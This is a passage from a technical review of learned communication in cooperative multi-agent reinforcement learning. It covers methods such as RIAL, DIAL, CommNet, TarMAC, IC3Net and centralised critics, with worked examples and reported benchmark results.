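They also require the team's joint observations to be informative enough that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. The number γ measures this informativeness. For a single sensor that is right with probability q in a two-state world, γ is 2q − 1, so a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time has γ = 0.6 and one that guesses at random has γ = 0. When observations are informative, old information soon loses its value, so the algorithm needs to keep only a recent part of the common information. Finally,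 the best prescriptions for a single step must be easy to compute, which is not true in general.

Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that a team can find a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time for several standard patterns of baseline sharing. Quasi-polynomial time grows roughly like n^(log n), which is slower than exponential growth but faster than any polynomial. For n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. The result holds for planning with a known model and for learning without one. Learning also takes a quasi-polynomial number of samples.

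The proof splits each time step into a sending step and an acting step, which turns the problem into an ordinary Dec-POMDP. It then adds any actions that influence other agents to the common information, so that the coordinator's belief no longer depends on past strategies. Finally, it shows that the team can translate the solution back to the original problem without loss.

The conditions are meant to rule out hard cases, but they also rule out some easy ones in which communication is most useful. The door game is trivial to solve, yet it violates the last condition in the table because B sees only a blank without A's observations. The rule about common information can also reduce what the team earns. Under that rule, A cannot decide whether to send based on what it saw, so it cannot use the code in which silence means "left". It must report always or never, and reporting is better only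 if c is below ½. At c = ½ the team earns 0.5, compared with 0.75 under the silent code.

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms on the tiger problem and a three-by-three grid task, with 20 random seeds each. All teams shared everything one step late. The table shows the total reward minus the cost of messages, with per-step rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Task and horizon | Delayed sharing only | Price 0.1 | Price 0.05 | Price 0.01 | Everything shared at once, free |
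|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 4 steps | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Tiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

In the tiger problem, the reward rises steadily as the penalty for sending messages falls, as the theory predicts. The grid follows the same pattern except in the last cell, where the team with complete information and no penalty earned 0.15, far less than the team with only delayed sharing. Since rewards are never negative, a team with ten steps could earn at least 0.48 by following its four-step policy. By Pynadath and Tambe's argument, the fully informed team could also imitate the team with delayed sharing. The low score must come from the algorithm, which found a poor policy although a much better one existed. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this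 result. The theorem about full reports compares the best policies available with and without them, so an algorithm that handles the additional information badly can still earn less reward.

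## How agents learn what to send

The theorems about free messages assume a planner that gives every agent the same code before the game starts, but learning agents start without one. In the door game, robot A has to learn what to send while robot B learns how to respond, and the team's reward is their only feedback. A one-bit message allows two perfect codes, since "1" can mean either left or right.

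### Treating a message as an action

The most direct method lets agents learn their messages the same way they learn their actions. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called it reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL. Each agent has a recurrent neural network that takes in its latest observation, the messages the others sent one step earlier, and a summary of its own past. The network outputs one Q-value for each action and one for each message. The agent picks the action and message with the highest Q-values, but 5 per cent of the time it explores at random. A message's Q-value moves towards the return that follows it.

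To make this work with deep Q-learning, Foerster and colleagues had to switch off experience replay, so that agents didn't train on outdated steps, and feed each agent's last action and message back into its network. They also tried sharing one network among all the agents.

Because the reward is shared, a useful signal that B misreads earns nothing, and A becomes less likely to send it again.

### Why learning may never start

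Suppose that A always opens the door with the parcel but sends "0" or "1" at random. The messages carry no information, so all four entries in B's table, one for each combination of message and door, approach ½, and B gains nothing by listening. Suppose also that B ignores the messages and always opens left. A then earns 1 when the parcel is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, whatever it sends, so A gains nothing by informing B. Neither robot can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium, like the inferior one in the climbing game.

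The equilibrium in which B ignores A's signals is stable in some tasks, as Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If one deterministic policy is best without messages, a receiver should go on ignoring signals that are close to random. In other tasks the equilibrium looks fragile, because any accidental pattern in A's signals would give B something to learn. For example, if A's signal is right 55 per cent of the time, B earns 0.55 by following it.

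The door game shows this effect if the parcel is on the left 70 per cent of the time. B then earns 0.7 on average by always opening left. If A's signal is right with probability q on either side, B earns q on average by following it, so it should do so only if q is above 0.7. A signal that is right 60 per cent of the time is no use to B, so B keeps ignoring it and A has no incentive to make it more accurate. Many learning algorithms also give agents a small bonus for random behaviour to keep them exploring, which pushes A's signals back towards noise.

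Foerster and colleagues analyse a game in which the sender gets no useful feedback until the agents share a code. Two agents each receive a random bit, s₁ and s₂. Agent 1 sends agent 2 one bit, and agent 2 then chooses an action a, which is 1 or 2. The team's reward is (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a), which is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. As long as agent 2 knows nothing about s₁, both of its actions earn 0 on average. Both of agent 1's messages therefore also earn 0 on average, so the rewards do not push its Q-values towards either one.

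### Passing the receiver's error back to the sender

Foerster and colleagues' second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the sender more detailed feedback. During training, the sender's network passes a real number m, the message, directly into the receiver's network, so the two form one larger network. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each parameter affects a network's error, can then continue from the receiver through the message into the sender.

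The door game shows why this helps. Suppose B's untrained network values the left door at ½ + 0.1m and the right door at ½ − 0.1m, and A sends m = 0 wherever the parcel is. A always opens the door with the parcel.

| Parcel | B opens | Reward | B's estimate | Change in m that reduces B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | ½ | Up |
| Left | Right | 0 | ½ | Up |
| Right | Left | 0 | ½ | Down |
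| Right | Right | 1 | ½ | Down |

For a given parcel position, the correction has the same sign whichever door B tries, so A learns to send a larger number when the parcel is on the left and a smaller one when it is on the right. At m = 1, B values the left door at 0.6 and the right at 0.4, so it opens the left door, and at m = −1 it opens the right. In RIAL, while B still chooses at random, A would see only that every message leads to an average reward of ½. DIAL needs B's network to respond at least slightly to m at the start, but randomly initialised networks almost always do.

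The real channel may carry only discrete symbols, and a network trained on real numbers could encode information in decimal places that rounding destroys. DIAL therefore adds random noise to m during training, usually with a standard deviation of 2, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a logistic function. If m is 0, noise of one standard deviation moves the output to between 0.12 and 0.88. If m is 6, the same noise leaves the output above 0.98. Only large positive or negative values survive the noise reliably, so each message can carry about one bit. After training, the agent sends 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. Without noise, the learned messages clustered in the middle of the range, where rounding changes them most.

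Foerster and colleagues first tested both methods on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one of n prisoners at random and takes that prisoner to a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner can switch on or off to leave a one-bit message for the next visitor. The prisoner can also announce that everyone has been in the room. The team earns 1 if this is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody makes the announcement within 4n − 6 days.

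With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without a shared network. DIAL with a shared network was fastest, and it learned a simple code. From the third day on, if no one has made an announcement, a visitor needs to know only whether one or two prisoners have been there before, which the bulb can show by being on or off. With four prisoners, a single prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies. DIAL with a shared network did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

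Two games with images of handwritten digits showed a clearer difference between the methods. In the first, each agent sees a red or green digit, sends one bit, and then chooses between two actions. The bit can describe the digit's colour or whether it is odd or even. Under the game's reward formula, a team earns an average of 0 without messages, 2 by exchanging colours, and 4 by exchanging whether their digits are odd or even. RIAL fluctuated around inferior codes, and DIAL did substantially better.

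In the second game, the agents exchange one bit per step and must name each other's digit at the fifth step. The last bit arrives too late to use, so four bits have to identify one of ten digits. DIAL with a shared network learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn. The useful reward comes several steps after the first bits, and DIAL's gradient can carry the error back to them.

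DIAL works only with centralised training because it combines the agents' networks. Eccles and colleagues object that such methods effectively treat several agents as one.

### Rewarding agents for signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues kept training the agents separately and added loss terms to get them out of the uninformative equilibrium. One term encourages positive signalling, meaning that a sender's messages depend on what it observed or will do. The other encourages positive listening, meaning that a receiver's actions depend on the messages.

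The signalling term builds on the mutual information between a message m and the sender's history x:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for an outcome that is certain. H(m | x) is the unpredictability that remains in m once the sender's history x is known.

| A's messages in the door game | H(m) | H(m given what A saw) | Mutual information |
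|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "1" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "1" for left, "0" for right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Maximising this quantity directly gave poor results. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the shape of the loss is to blame. A perfectly consistent sender would have to pass through a phase of random signals to get from one code to the opposite one, so gradual learning cannot easily switch codes. They used a gentler loss that keeps H(m | x) near a target of about half its maximum:

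L_signal = −λ H(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

The weight λ sets how strongly the loss favours varied messages overall.

For listening, the receiver learns a second policy, π̄, which predicts its own behaviour with the messages blanked out. The loss then rewards the distance between this policy and the real one, where x′ is the receiver's history without messages:

L_listen = −Σₐ | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |

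If B opens the left door with probability 0.9 after "1" and 0.1 after "0", and the two messages are equally common, π̄ gives each door probability ½. The distance between B's policy after either message and π̄ is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Neither term favours a useful code over a useless one. If A also saw the parcel's colour, reporting the colour would satisfy the signalling loss just as well as reporting the door. The terms only get the agents to use the channel, so that the team's reward can then favour better codes.

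Eccles and colleagues tested this in two games, with 50 training runs for each version. In the first, a speaker sees one handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who sees another digit and has to name the sum. Without communication, the listener is right a tenth of the time. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can see which of four tunnels holds a treasure but cannot reach it. The other can reach it but has to search the tunnels one by one.

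| Added loss terms | Digit sum: runs that learned to communicate | Treasure Hunt: runs that learned to communicate | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling only | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

They counted a run as communicating if its reward exceeded 0.2 in the digit game or 13 in Treasure Hunt, the best result in 50 runs without a channel. The order of events in the digit game supports their explanation of the trap. With the listening term, the reward the speaker could gain by using the channel rose before the listener's potential gain. With the signalling term, the listener's potential gain rose first.

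An alternative that rewards the speaker for influencing the listener produced no communication in any of the 50 digit runs. That reward does not require the messages to depend on what the speaker sees, so it gives the listener nothing to learn from.

Many Treasure Hunt runs still settled on poor codes. In a typical run with both terms, the agent that could see the treasure reported only whether it was in the rightmost tunnel. If it wasn't, the partner had to search the other three.

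Agents that communicate well with each other may be unable to communicate with a new partner, because their choice of symbols is arbitrary. Wittner describes a method by Li and colleagues that adds a supervised signal during training to align messages with natural language. People can then read the messages, and agents can work with partners they have not trained with.

### Averaging everyone's messages

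RIAL and DIAL tested small teams with short messages. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, designed a network called CommNet for larger teams whose size can change. Each agent j first encodes its observation as a vector hⱼ, known as its hidden state. In every round of communication, it receives the average of the other agents' vectors and uses it to update its own:

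cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

hⱼ ← f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

J is the number of agents, and f is a small neural network that all the agents share. After the last round of communication, another layer turns agent j's hidden state, hⱼ, into probabilities for its actions. As in DIAL, gradients flow through the messages during training, but CommNet's messages remain real-valued vectors after training.

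The average of the messages does not depend on the order of the agents, and it still works when agents join or leave. But the receiver cannot tell from it who sent what. If one scout sends +1 and another sends −1, the receiver gets the same zero as when both are silent. In a team of ten, one agent's signal reaches the others at a ninth of its original strength.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a simulated traffic junction, which became a standard test of communication. Up to ten cars cross a four-way junction on a 14 × 14 grid, each on a fixed route. At every step, a car can move forward or brake. It sees only the squares next to it but can exchange messages with every other car. A collision carries a penalty of 10, and each car also receives a small penalty at every step that grows with the time since it arrived. Each game lasts 40 steps and fails if any cars collide. The table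 gives the percentage of failed games for three kinds of network. The last two have memory. An LSTM is a recurrent network built to retain information for longer.

| | Without memory | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 20.6 | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| One network controls all cars | 12.5 | 34.8 | 4.8 |
| Discrete messages, learned by trial and error | 15.8 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| CommNet | 2.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

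CommNet succeeded in about 90 per cent of games even when the cars could not see each other. Many of the messages were close to zero, so the cars had learned to stay nearly silent much of the time. A car sent other messages when it was at a particular place, and these coincided with another car braking.

On a harder map with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, CommNet's advantage nearly disappeared. It failed in 22.5 per cent of games, compared with 26.9 per cent for cars without messages, with standard deviations of about 6 points over five runs.

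Another of their tests resembles the matching game with the goal reversed. Five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, each pull one of five levers and earn more the more different levers they pull. Each agent knows only its own number. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement learning pulled 94 per cent of the levers on average, while agents that could not communicate pulled 59 per cent. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of communication, because agents choosing at random would pull about 67 per cent.

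### Choosing whom to hear

Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which each receiver has its own weights. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, split each message into a signature k, which describes the kind of agent it is meant for, and a value v, which holds the content. Each receiver computes a query q from its own hidden state. The weight that receiver j gives to sender i, and the combined message it receives, are

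αⱼᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d)

cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ

The dot product is large when the query and the signature match. Each has d entries, and d was 16 in most experiments. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 3 and 0 become weights of 0.95 and 0.05. In one game, an agent looking for a blue object began to attend to a teammate just as the teammate passed one, and the agent then went to that place.

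The benefit of attention over plain averaging depended on whether the agents needed different information. When four agents on a 50 × 50 map all looked for red objects, both methods succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time, against 83.6 per cent without messages. When the agents had different targets, the success rates were 85.8 per cent with attention, 82.4 per cent with averaging and 69.1 per cent without messages.

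On the hard traffic junction, cars without messages succeeded in 74.1 per cent of games and CommNet in 78.9 per cent. TarMAC reached 84.6 per cent with one round of messages per step and 97.1 per cent with two. The second round, in which an agent can respond to what it heard in the first, helped far more than making the messages longer. Messages whose content was a single number worked almost as well as those with 64 numbers.

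### Learning when to speak

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so attention alone cannot make an agent silent. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate to CommNet's average and called the result IC3Net:

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) C Σ gₖ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

C is a learned matrix. The gate gₖ is 1 if agent k speaks and 0 if it is silent. Because a yes-or-no choice has no gradient, the agents learn when to speak by trial and error, using a policy-gradient method, and learn what to send by backpropagation. Each agent learns from its own reward, so the method can be used when the agents' interests conflict.

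Singh and colleagues studied the gate in a game where predators with limited sight search for a stationary prey. When predators earned more for reaching the prey together, they kept their gates open almost all the time. When they had to share a fixed reward, they communicated mainly before reaching the prey and stopped afterwards. In every version, the prey could also communicate but learned not to.

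Singh and colleagues suggest keeping the gate open in cooperative tasks, because learning to operate it only slows training. This agrees with Pynadath and Tambe's theorem about full reports. A team has a reason to close its gates only if messages reduce its reward or the algorithm handles extra messages badly.

The gate also cannot explain IC3Net's best-known result, because Singh and colleagues fixed it open in those tests. On a traffic junction where cars saw only their own position, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3 per cent of games on the medium map and 72.4 per cent on the hard map, compared with 54.3 and 50.2 per cent for CommNet. Singh and colleagues credit the improvement to individual rewards, which make it easier to tell whose action caused a collision. CommNet scored much lower here than in Das and colleagues' tests because the cars could not see their surroundings, so success rates from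 different papers are not directly comparable.

*When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box because it learns from reward alone and does not explicitly represent uncertainty. The paper proposes basing the decision to send on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' beliefs. In the door game, A is certain where the parcel is and B gives each side probability ½, so the divergence of A's belief from B's is 1 bit. In the matching game, both robots know the whole state and the divergence is 0, so such a gate would stay closed even though the robots still need to agree on a door. A sender also needs to estimate what the receiver believes, which is hard without communication.

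### How precise a message has to be

These early systems now serve mostly as baselines or as parts of newer ones. According to Wittner's review, recent work has concentrated on attention and communication graphs. It has also dealt more directly with the limits of real channels. A gate controls how often an agent sends messages, but not how many bits each message takes. Even TarMAC's single-number message can have about four billion values if it is a standard 32-bit number.

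*Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets agents learn how precise to make their messages. The method extends an earlier technique, differentiable discrete communication learning. To send a real number z, the sender adds random noise ε between −δ/2 and δ/2, divides by the step size δ and rounds down to a whole number. The receiver takes the middle of the interval that this number stands for and subtracts ε, which it knows because both agents run identical random-number generators.

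For example, take δ = 1, z = 2.3 and ε = 0.4. The sender adds ε to z and rounds the sum, 2.7, down to 2. The receiver takes 2.5, the midpoint of the interval from 2 to 3, and subtracts 0.4 to get 2.1. Kapoor and colleagues prove that the error, here −0.2, is uniformly distributed between −δ/2 and δ/2 and independent of z. For training, the discrete channel therefore behaves like a continuous one with a little added noise, and the receiver's gradient passes through it without distortion.

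Larger whole numbers take more bits to send. The agents pay a penalty proportional to

log₂(2|z| / δ + 1)

which approximates an upper limit on the expected length of the message. It is 0 for z = 0 and 4 bits for z = 7.5 when δ = 1. The agents thus learn to give common messages small values of z.

In a simple test, a speaker told a moving partner which square of an 8 × 8 grid was the goal. Only six squares were ever goals, and their probabilities ranged from 51.5 to 0.3 per cent. The agents always succeeded. The speaker used 0.25 bits on average for the most common goal and about 16 for the rarest. The overall average was 4.75 bits, which Kapoor and colleagues compare favourably with the 6 bits that a fixed code for all 64 squares needs. But a fixed code for the six actual goals needs only 3 bits, and the theoretical minimum is 1.81. They attribute the gap partly to the approximate penalty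 and partly to a lack of practice, since the rarest goal came up only 52 times in training. A heavier penalty cut the messages to a few bits per episode, but the success rate fell to about 55 per cent.

They also added the method to existing systems, including a plain Transformer, the general-purpose attention network behind large language models. The table compares each system with its original version, which used 32-bit numbers. Changes in success are relative, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

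| Task | System | Change in success rate | Reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic junction, hard | IC3Net | +6.0% (0.05 to 13.4) | 37-fold |
| Traffic junction, hard | TarMAC | −5.8% (−10.7 to −0.6) | 12-fold |
| Traffic junction, hard | Plain Transformer | +0.04% (−0.15 to 0.22) | About 180,000-fold |
| Predator and prey, hard | TarMAC | +49.9% (−3.2 to 98.5) | 17-fold |
| Predator and prey, hard | Plain Transformer | −9.7% (−11.7 to −8.4) | About 7,600-fold |

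The savings are large in every row, while the effect on success varies. Kapoor and colleagues highlight a 467 per cent gain for IC3Net in simulated football, but their confidence interval of 12 to 428 per cent does not contain that estimate. The result for the Transformer on the traffic junction is firmer. Almost all of its original bits were redundant, although this alone doesn't show how much the cars needed the remaining ones.

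Kapoor and colleagues found that the plain Transformer matched or beat most specialised communication designs for a given number of bits, and they conclude that such designs may matter less than the ability to learn precision. The Transformer still uses attention between agents, so this result counts more against elaborate gates and schedules than against the idea behind TarMAC.

### Limited links and the order of speaking

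Many robots can communicate only with those nearby. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) let agents exchange vectors only with their neighbours, but several times per step. After one exchange, or hop, an agent has information from its neighbours, and after two hops it also has information from its neighbours' neighbours. If six robots are in a line, information from the last takes five hops to reach the first. At each hop, an agent uses attention to weight the vectors it receives.

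The method needs no centralised critic. Each agent trains its own policy and value estimate on its own observation and the summary it builds from messages. To keep these summaries compatible, agents repeatedly average their communication networks' parameters with their neighbours', and an extra loss penalises differences between neighbours' summaries.

This method equalled or beat three methods with centralised training on nine of ten StarCraft II maps. On the hard map where six units fight eight, it won 95.0 per cent of games, against 88.4 per cent for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic. Shaik and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier papers rather than rerunning them. Their agents also communicated during the test games, while the baselines acted on local information, so the comparison cannot separate the value of messages in training from their value in play.

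When Shaik and colleagues reduced the range from 9 units to 4 on the same map, the agents won 77.1 per cent of games with one hop, 83.7 per cent with three and 83.8 per cent with six. The standard deviations were between 7 and 10 points, so even the gain from one hop to three is uncertain. On a second map with ten agents, the win rate rose only from 90.6 per cent with one hop to 93.1 per cent with ten. Short-range communication seems to provide most of the benefit in these battles, where nearby units usually matter most.

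Agents can also learn the shape of their communication network. In *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had five agents on a 10 × 10 grid learn who should send to whom, without letting messages travel in a circle. Some agents therefore send first, and later ones can take the earlier agents' observations and chosen actions into account. The learned networks left out some possible links, and their longest chain always had two links.

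Zhang and colleagues then shuffled the order of speaking while keeping the number of links the same. The shuffling made little difference to a team of identical predators, which mainly used messages to see further, but it greatly slowed a team with specialised roles, whose learned order had followed the agents' functions.

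## The argument that communication reduces non-stationarity

Researchers also recommend communication to deal with partners that keep changing. Papoudakis and colleagues list it as one of five approaches to non-stationarity, because agents can stabilise their training by exchanging information about their observations, actions and intentions. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication*, call it "a vital means" of tackling both partial observability and non-stationarity. They explain that shared information gives agents a broader view of the environment and so a better basis for decisions.

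A broader view helps an agent that cannot see the state, but whether it helps an agent whose partner is still learning depends on what the partner shares.

### What sharing makes stationary in a single step

In the matching game, the robots have no observations worth sharing. For B, the value of the left door equals the probability that A opens it, which changes as A learns. If A truthfully announces its door before B chooses, B can instead keep a value for each combination of announcement and door. These values don't change as A learns, because a match is always worth 1 and a mismatch 0.

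In the door game, suppose A's messages are truthful and have a fixed meaning. The table gives the value to B of opening the left door, given A's message and current behavior.

| What B knows | A opens at random | A opens the parcel's door | A always opens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The parcel is on the left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A will open left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

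Only the last row is constant. If B knows only where the parcel is, its reward still depends on whether A will open the same door. If B knows only A's choice, it has to infer where the parcel is, and what the choice reveals about that also depends on A's policy. If B knows both, its reward is given by the team's reward function R(s, a), which learning does not change.

### Why the gain is partial over several steps

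In a longer game, the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) are also fixed once B knows the state and the joint action. But an agent that learns values needs to estimate the rewards to come as well:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

V^π(s′) is the expected return from the next state if all the agents follow their current policies, π. It changes when any of those policies changes.

For example, suppose B first decides whether the team takes a sure reward of 0.7 or enters a room with two doors. The team earns 1 if both robots open the left door, 0.2 if both open the right door, and 0 otherwise. A announces its door and B opens the same one. While A chooses at random, the room is worth 0.6 on average, so with γ = 0.9 entering it is worth 0.54, less than the sure reward. Once A has learned to open the left door, entering is worth 0.9.

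Although B knows the state and A's current action at every step, its estimate is still out of date because A doesn't choose a door until the next step. The error can also perpetuate itself, because if B always takes the sure reward, A never practises in the room.

The team's optimal value function does not have this problem:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over joint actions, so no agent's current policy appears in the formula. Going on is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the start, whatever A's current policy is. A team that applies Q-learning to joint actions is in effect a single learner, so Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies to it. This requires every agent to know the state, the joint action and the shared reward.

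However, a fixed target does not guarantee coordination, because several joint actions can tie for best, as in the matching game. Q* is also the most the team could earn, which may be far more than it earns now, as in the climbing game while the partner still chooses at random.

### Sharing only during training

The non-stationarity caused by partners' learning needs a remedy only during training, whereas B needs a message in every round of the door game. *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (Wang, Everett and How, 2019) therefore distinguishes between agents pooling their experience while they update their networks and agents sending each other observations or beliefs while they carry out the task.

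The centralised critic belongs to the first kind. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced a method called MADDPG, which gives each agent its own centralised critic. They justify it with an equation:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π′₁, …, π′ₙ)

Given the state and all the actions, the next state has the same distribution whether the agents follow policies π or π′. Lowe and colleagues conclude that the environment is stationary even as the policies change.

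This is true of the transitions, but the critic learns values. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next joint action, which the agents' policies choose. The target therefore still depends on the policies that the equation removes, just as A's later choice of door affected the value of going on to the room. Lowe and colleagues note that the update requires the other agents' policies, which are often available in a simulator. They also let each agent estimate the others' policies from their behaviour, which worked equally well in a communication task.

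That task resembles the door game. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and a listener has to move there. The listener reached the target 84.0 per cent of the time with MADDPG and 32.0 per cent with DDPG, the same basic method except that each agent's critic sees only that agent's information. With four other standard methods, the rate was between 13.6 and 24.8 per cent. Under these methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the speaker received inconsistent feedback, because it was penalised for a correct symbol whenever the listener went the wrong way.

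Every team in this experiment had the same message channel, but the channel alone did not overcome the difficulties of learning together. Most teams could use it only once the training algorithm pooled their information.

MADDPG is no longer widely used, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but many later methods have adopted its centralised critic.

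### What a centralised critic leaves unsolved

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, once the critics have converged, centralised and separate critics give each agent's policy the same update on average. A separate critic learns the average of the joint values over what the partners do:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

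A centralised critic distinguishes the joint values, but an agent's policy cannot depend on what its partners see or choose, so the policy update averages over them. In the climbing game, a centralised critic learns that the best joint action gives a reward of 11. While the partner chooses at random, however, the critic's scores for agent 1's action a are 11, −30 and 0 equally often. These still average −6.33, so the agent learns to avoid a. In 50 runs per method, teams with either type of critic settled on a poor joint action, whereas a central controller always found the best one.

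Lyu and colleagues also proved that a centralised critic makes policy updates at least as variable as separate critics do. In their Morning Game, the team earns 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other combinations. If the partner chooses its drink at random, a separate critic scores cereal at 1.5 every time, while a centralised critic scores it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink.

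The centralised critic helps with learning the values. In the door game, B's own table entries lag behind changes in A's policy. A critic with an entry for each combination of parcel, A's door and B's door needs no correction when A's policy changes, because each entry is fixed at 1 or 0. Lyu and colleagues point out that in tasks with several steps, the values of both kinds of critic change with the policies, but they expect this to be less of a problem for the centralised critic because its learning targets vary less. They describe the choice as a trade-off between outdated values and noisy policy updates.

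Centralised and decentralised critics performed about equally well in most of the test domains. In the decentralised tiger problem, teams with a centralised critic did worse. They eventually learned to open an agreed door at the first step without listening, which avoids the heavy penalty for opening different doors.

A critic that uses the true state instead of the agents' histories can also bias the policy updates when the agents see only part of the state, as Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the tiger problem, for example, listening does not move the tiger, so a critic that uses only the state assigns the same future value before and after they listen, and the agents get no credit for what they learned. Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that uses both the state and the histories, which removes the bias but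 makes the updates even more variable.

### Telling neighbours about a policy

Agents can also describe their policies to each other during the task. In the matching game, if A reports that it will open left with probability p, B's expected reward is p for the left door and 1 − p for the right. These formulas stay the same as A learns, so B needs only the current value of p.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) builds this idea into a protocol called NeurComm. Each agent sends its neighbours its observation, its action probabilities from the previous step and a summary of its memory. Sharing observations is meant to improve observability, and sharing action probabilities is meant to reduce non-stationarity.

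NeurComm was tested on traffic lights, in a simulated 5 × 5 grid and a model of 28 junctions in Monaco, and on platoons of eight vehicles that have to keep a steady distance. The table gives the average cost during test runs, so lower is better. The agents without messages had critics that received their neighbours' actions as input.

| Task | No messages | Neighbours' policies only | CommNet | NeurComm |
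|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic grid | 160.2 | 155.9 | 165.1 | 136.1 |
| Monaco | 369.7 | 359.4 | 263.0 | 226.3 |
| Platoon, catching up | 261.7 | 57.8 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Platoon, slowing down | 2,209 | 697.9 | 950.8 | 934.7 |

Sharing policies alone reduced the cost by about 3 per cent in the traffic tasks and by 68 to 78 per cent in the platoons, where it worked better than sending richer messages. Collisions carry a large penalty, though, so a few crashes can dominate the platoon averages. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in tasks that demand quick reactions. In separate tests, adding policies to a basic protocol improved learning in some tasks but made little difference in the easiest one.

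By design, agents communicate before they act, so they can send only the previous step's action probabilities. Information from an agent d links away arrives d − 1 steps late. Chu and colleagues conclude that the remaining non-stationarity comes mainly from limited information about future actions.

Multiplying the reward of an agent d links away by α^d also reduced non-stationarity without messages. With α below 1, each agent's learning depends less on distant partners. Agents without messages usually did best with α at 0.8 or 0.9, while NeurComm did best with α at 1 in every task.

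### Announcing a plan

A message about future actions could fill the gap that Chu and colleagues identify. If A tells B that it will open left in the room, B can immediately assign going on a value of 0.9.

*Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method of this kind called Intention Sharing. Each agent predicts what the others will do, uses a learned model of the environment to imagine several steps ahead, and sends a summary that emphasises the most important parts of the imagined trajectory. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), agents also compress an imagined trajectory into a message, so teammates do not have to infer the plan from individual actions. In *IntNet* (2026), a system for cooperative driving, vehicles share observations and action probabilities, then exchange predictions of their future actions.

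The difficulty is that each agent's plan depends on a guess about the other agents' plans. Suppose that in the matching game each robot picks a door at random and both announce their choices at the same moment. If both keep to their announcements, they match half the time. If both switch to the door the other announced, they still match only half the time, because robots that announced different doors swap doors. They always match if A keeps to its announcement and B goes to the door A announced.

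When agents change their policies after announcing them, the announcements are no longer true. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this problem "message deceiving" and proposes arranging agents in a hierarchy in which information about intentions flows only one way.

### Choosing in order

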